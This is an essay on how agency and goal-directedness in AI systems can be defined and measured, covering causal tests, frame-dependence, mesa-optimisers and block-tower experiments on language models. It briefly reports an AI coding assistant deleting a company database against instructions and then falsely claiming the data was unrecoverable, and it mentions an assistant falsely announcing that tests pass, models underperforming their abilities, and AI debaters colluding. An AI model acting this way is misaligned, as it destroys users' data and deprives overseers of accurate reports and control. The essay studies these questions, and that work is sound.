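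Some existing tests come close to checking this. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes how testers can interrupt an AI agent on a desktop computer with pop-up windows or network failures, then check whether it makes a new plan or keeps clicking blindly. This shows whether the agent recovers from a disturbance, but not whether it would choose differently if its commands had other effects, because once it closes a pop-up window, every command does what it did before. According to the paper, most benchmarks score the quality of results and don't explicitly test whether a model's predictions change appropriately when its actions change.

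### Systems that return to a target

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a much smaller set of targets, and continues to do so when disturbed. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it improves the new one and reaches the same answer. A satellite isn't an optimising system, because after a push it stays in its new orbit.

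The definition also excludes bottle caps. A cap keeps water in a bottle, but a molecule that gets out has no tendency to go back in. The rock in the pipe is excluded for the same reason, since it won't return if someone pulls it out. A ball in a valley does meet the definition. It rolls to the bottom from wherever in the valley someone puts it, even if someone pushes it on the way down.

Flint treats this as a matter of degree. A barrier halfway down the valley would stop the ball alone, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over, so the ball and robot together can cope with more. Flint also asks whether a tiny change could give the system a different target. Altering a few memory cells might make the robot carry the ball to the top of the hill, but no tiny change to the ball would make it roll somewhere else.

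Applying both definitions to the examples so far gives these results:

| System | Returns to a target after a disturbance | Adapts when its actions have other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Rock in a pipe | no | no |
| Ball in a valley | yes | no |
| Thermostat and the room it heats | yes | no |
| Thermostat, room and designers | yes | yes |
| Robot with a table, heading for C | yes | no |
| Robot with a map, once it learns of the rewiring | yes | yes |

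Flint's test is easier to run, because moving a ball or opening a window takes less work than changing what actions do. But it includes far more than most people would call agentic, as Flint intends. A tree counts as an optimising system because it grows towards its full size even after losing a branch, though Flint says it isn't a goal-directed agent. Flint also declines to divide a system into a part that optimises and a part that it acts on. Kenton and colleagues object that this leaves open which part is the agent. They doubt that looking for changes that give the system a new target would help identify it, because a change almost anywhere in a system will alter its results.

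### When the goal is to have no preference

A constant utility function makes every action optimal, and *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) shows that this is a problem in causal models too. The paper calls a variable an agent, relative to a given utility function and a given notion of rationality, if it responds rationally to every setting of the other mechanisms. If the utility function is constant, every response is rational, so every variable in every model is an agent, including one that represents a rock. The paper comments that describing something this way makes no false predictions, but no "non-vacuous" ones either.

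They therefore define a *non-trivial* agent as one whose behaviour also differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The rock fails this condition because its size is the same in every pipe. The rubber plug meets the condition because it changes with the pipe. Under a constant utility function, its changes are as rational as any others, so it counts as a non-trivial agent relative to that function. To exclude the plug, a tester has to also rule out constant utility functions or add a check like the one Kenton and colleagues use.

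The condition is more useful for ruling agents out. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent in a simplified model of the system if none of the parts behind the group's action adapts to other mechanisms. The result requires the simplified model to reproduce the effects of interventions on the detailed one, without losing information about what the group responds to. This could matter for networks of AI systems that might start to act as a single agent. They mention safety methods in which two AI systems debate each other, which could fail if the debaters worked together towards a goal of their own.

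They also test whether a country acts like a single agent. In their simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries vote on how much pollution to allow, and the researchers change the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might. They then predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with its own utility function. When each country adopts the median vote, the error of these predictions is 88.6% lower than that of a baseline that assumes the changes have no effect. When a randomly chosen citizen decides for each country, the error is 9.3% higher than that of a similar baseline. So describing a country as an agent can fail, although part of the failure here comes from the unpredictable choice of citizen.

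### Predicting choices in a new setting

A system that keeps succeeding when the mechanisms around it change must in some sense keep track of what causes what. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that makes this precise. An observer tells an agent which change is in force and sees which policy it chooses. If the agent does well under enough different changes, an observer who knows its utility function can work out a causal model of its surroundings from its choices. In a simple version, the observer could offer the mouse a lever that delivers cheese with a known probability. If the mouse prefers the lever exactly when that probability is above 0.70, it acts as though it knows the chances on the ice.

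In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an observer who has seen an agent in only one setting can infer about its choices in others. They make the generous assumptions that the agent always chooses what it believes is best, that the observer knows the agent's goal, and that the agent's beliefs about the effects of each action are correct in the familiar setting.

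In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, which we can call a pill and an injection. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can tell which type a patient is. The AI system must then treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. The table shows which treatments work for each type, first in the familiar setting and then according to two models of the world that the AI system might have learned.

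| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | What works in the familiar setting | What works at pressure 1, first model | What works at pressure 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | injection | injection | injection |
| 2 | 0 | injection | neither | pill |
| 3 | 0 | pill | injection | pill |
| 4 | 1 | both | both | both |
| 5 | 0 | neither | injection | pill |

Both models make the same predictions in the familiar setting, where the injection works for three types out of five and the pill for two. An AI system with either model would give the injection, so watching it there could not show which model it has. With the second drug, the first model predicts a success rate of 0.8 for the injection and 0.2 for the pill. The second predicts 0.4 for the injection and 0.8 for the pill, so an AI system with that model would switch to the pill.

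The observer has never seen how the 60% of patients whose blood pressure is normally 0 respond when it is 1. In the worst case for the injection, which is the second model, all of them recover on the pill and none on the injection. In the best case, the reverse is true. The injection's advantage could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer *can* rule out a choice. In this example, the observer can rule out the pill if and only if

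P(pressure 1 and recovery, with the injection) − P(pressure 1 and recovery, with the pill) > 1 − P(pressure 1).

Here the left side is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and the right side is 0.6, so the condition fails. Among patients whose blood pressure is already 1, the injection always works and the pill works half the time. If those rates stayed the same, the condition would hold once more than two-thirds of patients in the familiar setting had a blood pressure of 1. An observer can predict more when the new setting resembles situations that were common in the old one.

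Weaker assumptions make prediction harder. If the AI system's beliefs about the familiar setting can be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probabilities, the range for the injection's advantage widens to between −0.55 and 0.88. If the AI system is pursuing a stand-in for recovery, and nothing connects it to actual recovery, the range is from −1 to 1 and the observer cannot predict the system's choice from its behaviour. The same is true if the AI system learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, even when the observer knows the goal.

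These results apply to an observer who sees only the AI system's behaviour, and one who could read its model of the world directly might not face the same limits. The results also do not show that AI systems are unpredictable in practice, because Bellot and colleagues constructed the two models in the example to favour opposite treatments.

### What interventions add and what they cost

Bellot and colleagues prove that the range narrows when the agent also has correct beliefs about other settings and the observer has data from those settings. In the medical example, the observer could give the AI system simulated patients who take the second drug, let it learn how they respond, and see which treatment it chooses. Such an intervention lets the tester observe how the system responds to a change instead of inferring it from past behaviour, but only for the changes the tester tries.

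The number of possible experiments grows quickly with the number of variables. With six variables that each have two settings, the algorithm's first step has 30 ordered pairs to compare, and for each pair the other four variables have 16 combinations of settings. Each additional variable doubles the number of combinations. Kenton and colleagues point to more efficient methods, though these usually rely on further assumptions. The tester also has to know how to measure and set each mechanism, which is easy in a simulation but may be impossible for an AI system on the open internet. Some experiments are dangerous outside a simulation, such as swapping the commands for archiving and deleting files in a company's live records.

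A tester can also run every experiment and still miss the adaptation. Suppose a robot tosses a coin to choose between left and right, and reverses its choice whenever someone swaps the controls. It goes left half the time both before and after the swap, so comparing frequencies shows no difference. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) describes this case abstractly and notes that the outputs would always differ if the tester could repeat the run with the same coin toss and the controls swapped. A tester can do this with software that allows its random numbers to be fixed, but not with an animal such as a mouse.

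The result also depends on which variables the tester includes. If a model of the icy grid leaves out the cheese, the algorithm will label the mouse's position as its goal, because the tester cannot separate reaching a square from eating what is there.

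## Which thing is the agent, and for which observer

Before testing a system by changing the effects of its actions, a tester must decide what counts as part of the system. The thermostat, for example, counted as an agent only together with its designers. Compression and prediction scores require the same decision, because they apply to a policy and the tester must say which system's policy it is. A robot's casing is a natural boundary, but a language model has no casing, and people use a name like "Claude" for several different things.

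### The candidates in a language-model system

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to repair a program that fails its tests. The assistant's first edit doesn't work, so it reads the error message and tries a second, which needs a software library that the computer doesn't have. It then finds a different library, and with the third edit the tests pass. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on who should answer for what AI agents do, treats behaviour like this as goal-directed because the system tries another approach when one fails. But it isn't obvious which thing is pursuing the goal.

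The agent could be the *weights*, the numbers fixed by training. Together with the network's design, they define the function that the model computes. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports three reasons why the philosopher David Chalmers rejects this candidate: the function is abstract, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different contexts. While the assistant repairs this program, the same weights may be in use in other conversations to write a poem or to plant bugs for a student exercise, so the goal "make the tests pass" predicts very little of the function's behaviour across all of them.

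A machine running the model is at least a physical thing, but companies often spread one conversation over several machines, each of which handles many other conversations at the same time. If each edit came from a different data centre, no machine made more than one attempt.

Philosophers have therefore looked for something tied to the conversation. A *virtual instance* is the model as it runs on a single conversation, whichever machines it uses. Some services switch models partway through a conversation, for example from a standard model to one that reasons at length. Chalmers prefers the *thread*, a sequence of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before.

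Another candidate is the character, or *persona*, that the model presents. Training and written instructions usually make it a helpful assistant, but the same weights can produce a bored contractor who gives up after one attempt. The persona can also disappear while the model keeps working. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), researchers removed the standing instructions that gave long-running agents their personas. Some agents then kept responding in a seemingly appropriate way but identified themselves as "Claude, an AI assistant".

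The last candidate is the model together with its scaffold. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes an agent called Ada, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, a model that has no memory between sessions. The scaffold, which is software outside the model, adds relevant memories, a fixed statement of identity and a list of eleven values to the model's input. If Ada returned to an unfinished repair the next day, the scaffold would have preserved the goal overnight.

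The table shows how each candidate applies to the repair, assuming that each edit came from a different machine, that a reasoning model took over for the third edit, and that the scaffold automatically sent each error message back to the model.

| Candidate | Edits it made | Did it keep trying after a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the standard model | the first two, along with work in many other conversations | no single aim fits all its work |
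| One machine | one | no |
| Virtual instance of the standard model | the first two | yes, once |
| Thread | all three | yes |
| Character | all three, if both models played it | yes, while the role lasted |
| Model with its scaffold | all three | yes |

Even the last answer doesn't show where the persistence came from. If the scaffold has the rule "when the tests fail, ask again", some of the persistence came from the programmer who wrote the rule. A tester could remove the rule and let the model decide when to stop. If the model then stopped after the first failure, it would be persistent only when its scaffold included the rule.

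### Whether anything lasts from one step to the next

The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that no lasting character takes part in a conversation. *What's it like to be a chat?* (Keeling and Street, 2026) explains his point that one step may run in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas, with only a transcript connecting them. If a patient saw a different doctor at each visit, giving each doctor a full transcript of the earlier visits wouldn't make them all the same doctor.

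Keeling and Street reply that two copies of a model are much more alike than two doctors. If the second doctor had all of the first one's memories and dispositions, the comparison would no longer support Birch. They also argue that the user and the model create the character together, as players do in Dungeons and Dragons, so the character is not inside the model, and part of its mind is in the user's brain. This would make the user part of the agent, which seems less natural for a coding assistant that works alone for hours after one request.

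Beckmann and Butlin give a different reply, which relies on the lists of numbers that a language model stores for each word-fragment and uses when it processes later fragments. In Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, predicting the fragment after the 101st draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. Beckmann and Butlin argue that these links connect the steps far more richly than a transcript could. However, a model with the same weights can recalculate all these numbers from the transcript, so it isn't clear that they add anything to the transcript and weights that Birch already considered.

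Pursuing a goal probably requires less continuity than being one mind. If one doctor's drug fails, another doctor at the same practice can read this in the notes and prescribe a different one. The practice is then trying to cure the patient, even though no single doctor prescribed both drugs. Similarly, a conversation thread can pursue a repair if each step takes account of earlier failures, whether or not any mind lasts through the whole thread.

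### What an agent must have

In the standard philosophical theory, agency is the capacity to act intentionally, for reasons that involve beliefs and desires. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, gives the example of someone asking a question because they want to know something and believe the listener may know it. By this standard, the assistant is an agent if it edits the file because it wants the tests to pass and believes the edit will help. But the belief, the desire and the action may belong to different candidates for the agent. A belief that the fault is in line 40 arises only in this conversation, a general inclination to help may come from the weights, and the scaffold carries out the edit.

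Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), object that the standard theory of agency excludes most animals because it requires beliefs and desires. They instead model agents as systems whose goals and actions always depend on what they have learned as individuals, what they are able to do, and their surroundings. They concluded that language models weren't agents yet, but that adding memory and tools might make them agents. A defender of the standard theory could answer that a cat does have simple beliefs and desires, in which case the disagreement is about how to tell whether something has them.

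#### Interpretationism

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman gave one answer in a 2025 paper on what ChatGPT wants. Their definition, quoted in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), is a version of Dennett's and requires the attributed beliefs and desires to predict the system's actions "sufficiently well". They also use it to choose among candidates for the agent, favouring one whose behaviour fits a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires without dividing the system too finely. The weights fail because their behaviour varies so much between conversations. A separate agent for every word would divide the system too finely, since nobody could use that agent's desires to predict the next word.

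Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that any system that chooses by predicting the next word must have intransitive preferences. Such preferences rule out perfect rationality, but the definition requires only that the predictions be good enough. The largest models Mazeika and colleagues tested also produced very few preference cycles.

A more serious problem is that observers know neither the beliefs nor the desires. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, accept Dennett's approach but find it hard to apply to language models. An observer can often work out a system's beliefs, desires or actions from the other two. With animals, the observer can usually assume hunger, fear and a few other drives, and so infer beliefs from actions. With a language model, the observer may have only the actions. Suppose the coding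 assistant announces that the program works when the tests still fail. It may want to help and wrongly believe that the tests pass, or it may want to appear finished and know that they don't. Observing the assistant in more situations can separate these explanations, but Smith and colleagues warn that changing the situation often changes a model's beliefs too, or prompts it to play a role.

#### Playing a role

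In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed that language models play characters without having the characters' mental states. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, illustrate this with an actor playing Hamlet. The audience can say that Hamlet killed Polonius because he mistook him for Claudius, without attributing that mistake to the actor. Shanahan and colleagues added that, unlike an actor, a language model has no goals of its own behind the role, and called this "role play all the way down". At the start of a conversation the model could play many characters, and each word it produces narrows the range.

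On this view, the coding assistant's persistence belongs to the character, and an instruction to play the bored contractor should remove it. Berger and Dung cite a 2026 experiment consistent with this view. A researcher trained a probe that seemed to track how much a model liked a task. When the model played its usual assistant character, the probe's reading was high for maths and low for writing phishing e-mails, but the reading for phishing became high when it played an evil character. So if the probe tracked a preference, the preference seemed to belong to the character.

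The main objection, from Chalmers, is that if a model never drops a character, saying that it merely plays the character leads to the same predictions as saying that it has the character's beliefs and desires. Defenders of role play could look for a difference inside the model, but they would have to say what it is. The objection is especially relevant here because, according to research Berger and Dung discuss, models tend to stay in the assistant character during coding tasks but drift away from it in philosophical or emotional conversations. Shanahan has since suggested that some systems built on language models may be best described in terms of beliefs and desires.

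Berger and Dung propose testing whether the model itself has a goal or is playing a role by comparing what its behaviour responds to. The behaviour should depend more on what is at stake if the model has a goal, and more on descriptions of the character and how often similar characters appeared in the training data if it is playing a role. A tester could tell the coding assistant that the program controls a hospital's ventilators, and separately tell the assistant that it is a bored contractor, then see which changes the number of attempts more. Neither result would be conclusive, because a conscientious character would also try harder for a hospital. To make that explanation less likely, Berger and Dung suggest removing texts by such characters from the training data and checking whether the behaviour remains.

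#### Dimensions and degrees

John Symons and Syed Abumusab argued in 2024 that studying agency in dimensions and degrees is more realistic, and more useful for the ethics of AI, than setting a threshold. A profile along these dimensions can record that the thread recovers from failures but ends within an hour, and that the weights last for months without working towards any one repair. Someone still has to choose first whether to profile the thread or the weights.

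Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil object that having some agent-like qualities is different in kind from being an agent. People rely on machines, but they trust agents and give them responsibilities, so calling something an agent changes how they treat it. This is a good reason to want a yes-or-no answer, but it doesn't show that agency itself has a sharp boundary. For example, a hospital might let an assistant work unsupervised only above a certain level of reliability, and someone would have to choose that level.

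### The four choices behind a verdict

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any verdict on agency depends on choices such as where to draw the system's boundary and which theory to use. They divide an account by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) into four conditions and argue that each requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle.

1. **An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or as part of the world. For a learning program, the boundary could include its random number generator and the whole of its neural network, or only the last few layers. Some quantities, including which policy is best, change with the boundary. For the coding assistant, the choice is among the candidates already described.
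2. **An agent is the source of its own actions.** A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall that falls over was pushed by a wrecking ball. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs a list of causes to consider. If the list contains only the assistant's edits and the test results, the edits seem to start with the assistant. If it also includes the user's request and the scaffold's rule for trying again, they seem to start elsewhere.
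3. **An agent has a goal.** Since any behaviour fits some goal, even that of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, the tester needs a principle for picking out meaningful goals, such as simplicity or usefulness for prediction.
4. **An agent adapts what it does in the light of its goal.** The assistant wrote a different edit after an error message, which counts as adapting if any change in output does. But its weights stayed the same, so its policy can also be described as fixed. The tester has to choose which changes count.

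Barandiaran and colleagues combined the last two conditions into one, but this doesn't affect the argument. If each condition depends on a choice, and agency requires all of them, then agency depends on those choices too. Abel and colleagues call the four choices together a *reference frame*. The claim "the assistant is an agent" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the frame.

The argument shows that a tester has to make these choices, but not that the choices always matter. Abel and colleagues say that in some cases two plausible lists of causes give different verdicts on the source of an action. When they discuss adaptation, they say the same of many systems, though not all. If every plausible frame gave the same answer for a system, the choice of frame would be harmless. They also call the choices arbitrary, but a tester who must choose a boundary may have good reasons for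 choosing one rather than another. They describe their case as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to future work.

### Whether a relative verdict can be tested

Velocity also depends on a frame, and people measure it every day. If a train travels at 30 metres per second and a passenger walks forward at 1, the passenger is moving at 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Both figures are correct, and anyone who knows the frame can check them. Similarly, a tester can state that the agent is the thread, list the causes and possible goals, and say which changes count as adapting. Another tester who accepts these choices can repeat the test, which may show that the assistant isn't an agent in that frame.

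The comparison with velocity is imperfect. Someone who knows the train's speed can convert one figure into the other, but no such rule exists for agency. The circling robot's MEG is low for goals about time spent in each room and as high as possible for goals about the whole sequence of rooms, and knowing one score is not enough to work out the other. In physics, everyone also agrees on how fast the passenger moves relative to the train. It is harder to find a fact about agency that is the same in every frame. Even the robot that moves at random gets the highest score if the tester treats its die as something it observes and lets goals refer to its actions.

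### Whether some frames are better than others

Abel and colleagues say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. They suggest one based on Dennett, preferring the frame that gives the most predictive or explanatory power. Goldstein and Lederman's criteria already work this way for boundaries. A tester could try each candidate for the coding assistant, find the goal that best predicts its behaviour, and keep the candidate for which a simple goal predicts the most. This rules out goals tailored to fit the behaviour, which removes much of the freedom in choosing a frame. But testers still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity, and they may decide differently.

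In *How to Count AIs*, what counts as an agent depends on the purpose of the judgement. The paper uses the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either behaves badly. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two agents. If both twins are happy whenever either gets what she wants, punishing only one won't deter them, and the law should treat them as a single agent. The paper concludes that the boundaries between AI agents must follow the structure of their goals. Three copies of a coding assistant working on one bug might then count as one agent, while two copies negotiating for rival companies might count as two.

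This principle requires identifying the goals before drawing the boundary, but tests for goals need a boundary to start from. Trying several boundaries and comparing the results would avoid this circularity. A more basic limit is that people draw the boundary for different purposes. A court wants to know what it can deter, whereas a developer may want to know whether retraining the weights would stop a behaviour. Beckmann and Butlin accept that there may be no single correct way to draw the boundary, and *The Artificial Self* argues that an AI system has many coherent options for where to draw it, including around the instance, the model or the persona.

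In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, rather than a property to look for. They add that the attribution can change with the observer and the situation. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". In one experiment they cite, some people had the impression that a chatbot was an agent after talking to it, and others didn't. Rajcic and Søgaard reach a similar conclusion about measures of goal-directedness.

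Something can be measurable even when observers disagree about it. People can disagree about whether a room is warm, but a thermometer will give them all the same reading. Anyone who reads the coding assistant's log can see that it tried a different edit after the first one failed, whatever they think about agency. Timaite and Castelle are more convincing when they warn that calling a system an agent can help companies shift blame away from themselves.

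*How to Count AIs* mentions a case from July 2025 in which an AI coding assistant deleted a company's database despite an instruction to change nothing, then falsely said the data could not be recovered. The assistant was the source of the deletion if we trace the causes back only as far as its commands. If we trace them back to the decision to give it access to live records, the people who made that decision were also a source. The paper argues that the law should be able to hold both the assistant and those people accountable, as it can with an employee and an employer.

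## Measuring goal pursuit in language models from outside and inside

A coding agent that doesn't fix a bug may lack the skill to fix it, or it may have the skill and not fully use it. Only the second case suggests that it wasn't really pursuing the goal. To tell the two cases apart, a tester can measure the agent's skill separately and compare it with what the agent does. The tester can also look inside the model for information about the goal and a plan to reach it. Researchers have tried both approaches on language models, mostly in toy worlds of blocks and mazes, where they can calculate the best possible action.

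### Comparing what a model does with what it could do

Everitt and colleagues call their measure *capability-conditioned goal-directedness*. It compares a model's average score on a task with the average score from acting at random and with the best average that the model's measured abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (best score within its ability − random score).

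Suppose a model has to build the highest tower it can. Choosing blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, the model builds 17 cm, and its abilities would allow 18 cm. Its goal-directedness score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 2/3, because it achieved two-thirds of the possible gain over chance. A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, 0 means it did no better than chance, and a negative score means it did worse. A score above 1 means the testers underestimated its abilities.

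The robot with poor wheels scores 1 for the goal of spending time in room C, because its 4.1 steps there are the most its wheels allow. The idle robot spends 5 steps in C when it could have spent 10, and random moves would give 3⅓, so it scores 0.25. A weak chess player who is trying hard to win also scores 1 on this measure if the moves are as good as the player's skill allows. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) gives the same player a low score for playing poor moves.

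The score still depends on which goal the tester chooses. The circling robot scores −0.05 if the chosen goal is to spend time in C, and 1 if the goal is to make exactly the moves it makes. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem by testing only goals they state in the prompt.

### Building towers from blocks

The hardest number to find is the best score a model is capable of. Everitt and colleagues chose tasks with several steps and tested each step separately. They then simulated how well the model would do on the whole task if it performed each step as well as it had in the separate test.

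In one task, the model has three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and must build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but a typical reading is wrong by about 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, averaging sixteen readings reduces the typical error from 0.8 cm to 0.2 cm. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers record its errors. Their simulation adds errors of this size to the true heights, picks the two blocks that seem tallest and records their true combined height. The average over 10,000 simulations is the best score within the model's ability.

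There were three other tasks:

- The researchers told the model the heights and asked it to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. With five blocks, there are only 15 ways to do this.
- The model also had to build the two towers. The environment replaced about one action in five with a random one, and just as often added an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
- The model had to do all of this without being told the heights.

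The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, though both seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring.

The models often took too few measurements. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built poor towers without taking any more.

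The goal-directedness score differed from success at the task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers the researchers had specified, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers, so they scored lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made mistakes on that task, but scored highly because they did about as well as their separate tests predicted.

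On the two-block task, Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when prompted to "really go for it", and shorter ones when told that its answer didn't matter. The encouragement contained no information about measuring blocks, so the improvement suggests that the model had been working below its ability. Even with encouragement, its towers were still far shorter than its abilities would have allowed.

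### Whether the separate tests measure full ability

A model that also makes little effort in the separate tests will seem less able than it is. Suppose the tower-builder measures carelessly there too, so the testers estimate that it could reach only 17.2 cm. Its score rises from 0.67 to 2/2.2 = 0.91, although it still builds a 17 cm tower. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks need less goal-directedness than long ones. They support this by noting that performance fell in the larger tasks and that the longer text didn't explain the fall. This shows that the models tried harder in the short tests, but not that they tried as hard as they could.

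The models also had to understand how the steps fit together, or a low score might just reflect poor planning. Their written reasoning showed that they nearly always understood this, though in three of the four tasks some models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

Goals that the prompt doesn't mention are harder to account for. Developers may train a model to give short answers and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early could be pursuing those goals very well while neglecting the tower. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only pursuit of the stated goal, and they compare such trade-offs to people balancing a task against saving their energy.

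If goal-directedness is a lasting property of a model, its scores should agree across tasks. The eight models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, with exceptions among the Gemini models, when the researchers counted how often a model rebuilt a collapsed tower or how many times it measured a single block. But the number of measurements is an unreliable sign of persistence, because the weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same output.

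Newer models have replaced all eight, so these scores don't describe current systems. The researchers also tried models that reason at length before acting, but these were hard to test because they often made up the environment's replies. The gap between effort and ability probably remains, since newer models wrote better entries in Zhou and Ackerman's competition when urged to do well. Tests of this kind are still uncommon. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) observes that most realistic tests of AI agents measure what models can do rather than what they tend to choose.

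### Defining an optimiser by how it works

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an *optimiser* by its internal structure instead of its behaviour. A system is an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger called this a very mechanistic definition and mentioned Dennett's intentional stance as an alternative.

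A bottle cap isn't an optimiser under this definition. Its designer searched for a shape that would keep water in a bottle, but the cap doesn't search for anything. Training a neural network is also a search, for weights that do well at a task. The trained network may or may not carry out a search of its own.

Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish the objective that a system uses in its search from its *behavioural objective*, which is the one an ideal observer would infer from its behaviour. A brick has a behavioural objective, such as acting exactly as that brick does, but no search objective, because it doesn't search.

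In one of their examples, developers train a system to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The system may learn to search for doors or for red things, and in those mazes both objectives produce the same behaviour. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, the two objectives would take the system to different places. Someone who could identify the objective from the system's internals would know in advance where it would go.

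#### A giant lookup table

Suppose two robots can each be sent to any room in a 100-room maze. One plans a route on a map. The other has a table of 10,000 entries that lists the best next move for every combination of current room and target. The robots make the same moves, but only the one with the map is an optimiser under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Whoever filled in the table had to find the best moves, so the search took place before the second robot started, as it did for the bottle cap.

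As in the three-room building, telling both robots about a change, such as a blocked corridor, would reveal which one plans its route, unless the other robot's table already covers that change. The table's author could add entries for every possible blockage and every other change a tester might think of. With a large enough table, no experiment on the robots' behaviour could tell them apart, but a tester could still do so by examining how they work inside.

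Nobody could build such a table for a complicated task. A Go board, for example, has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so there are about 10¹⁷² possible arrangements, far too many for any physical table. A machine that plays well in positions nobody has seen before must calculate its moves somehow.

#### A Go network that doesn't look ahead

The calculation doesn't have to be a search. AlphaGo's policy network, one of Orseau and colleagues' examples, has no surrounding program that tries out possible continuations. If the network only recognises good moves, it isn't an optimiser under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, even though it may beat programs that are.

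Whether a Go network meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on what happens between its input and its output, which someone would have to investigate. Knowing that the designers added no search isn't enough to settle the question. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, a network whose designers built planning into its calculations, and argue that training could produce something similar without anyone intending it.

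The definition may miss some systems that pursue goals and include others that don't. A navigation app, for example, searches for the quickest route, with travel time as its explicit objective, but does nothing to make the driver follow that route. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

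It is also unclear what would count as explicitly representing an objective. A 2024 study by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues found that brain activity in mice tracked the animals' progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from this study that the mice could reach a goal without representing it explicitly. A tester who looked only for a stored description of the goal might miss that such an animal had one.

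### Training a classifier to recognise goal-directedness

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to avoid specifying in advance what an objective looks like inside a model. They started from two ways to generate policies. The first assigns random rewards throughout an environment and finds a nearly optimal policy for them. The second does the same but assigns rewards in only a few places. Most steps then earn nothing, so a good policy usually has to look further ahead. The goal-directedness of a policy is the ratio

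P(policy given sparse rewards) / P(policy given dense rewards).

A classifier can estimate this ratio. If it is trained on equal numbers of both kinds of policy and gives a new policy an 80% chance of coming from sparse rewards, the estimated ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

A simpler version, tested in small random environments with ten states and four actions, compared optimised policies with random ones. The best clue to whether a policy had been optimised was how often it stayed in the same state, since optimised policies did this less.

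For language models, Xu and Rivera replaced rewards with training signals. They trained versions of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, scoring every word-fragment in a text for some versions and only one randomly chosen fragment for others. They then trained a classifier to distinguish these versions by their activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, and tested it on models they had trained on different maths problems. The classifier correctly ranked models trained on one fragment per text as the most sparsely trained, followed by those trained on ten and then those trained on all.

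The paper describes these results as preliminary. The main difficulty is linking them to goals, because predicting one random fragment of a text requires no more foresight than predicting every fragment. The sparsely trained models also received much less feedback from each text, so the classifier may have detected how far training had changed a model.

Rajcic and Søgaard tried to read goals from weights instead. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into groups, and gave their weights to a separate classifier. The classifier did no better than chance at telling which task a network had learned. They conclude that the same goal can take so many forms inside different networks that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable.

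The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, that raw weights are a poor guide to which task a network has learned, because two networks can have very different weights and still sort points in the same way. Anyone could still identify the task by giving the network a few points to sort.

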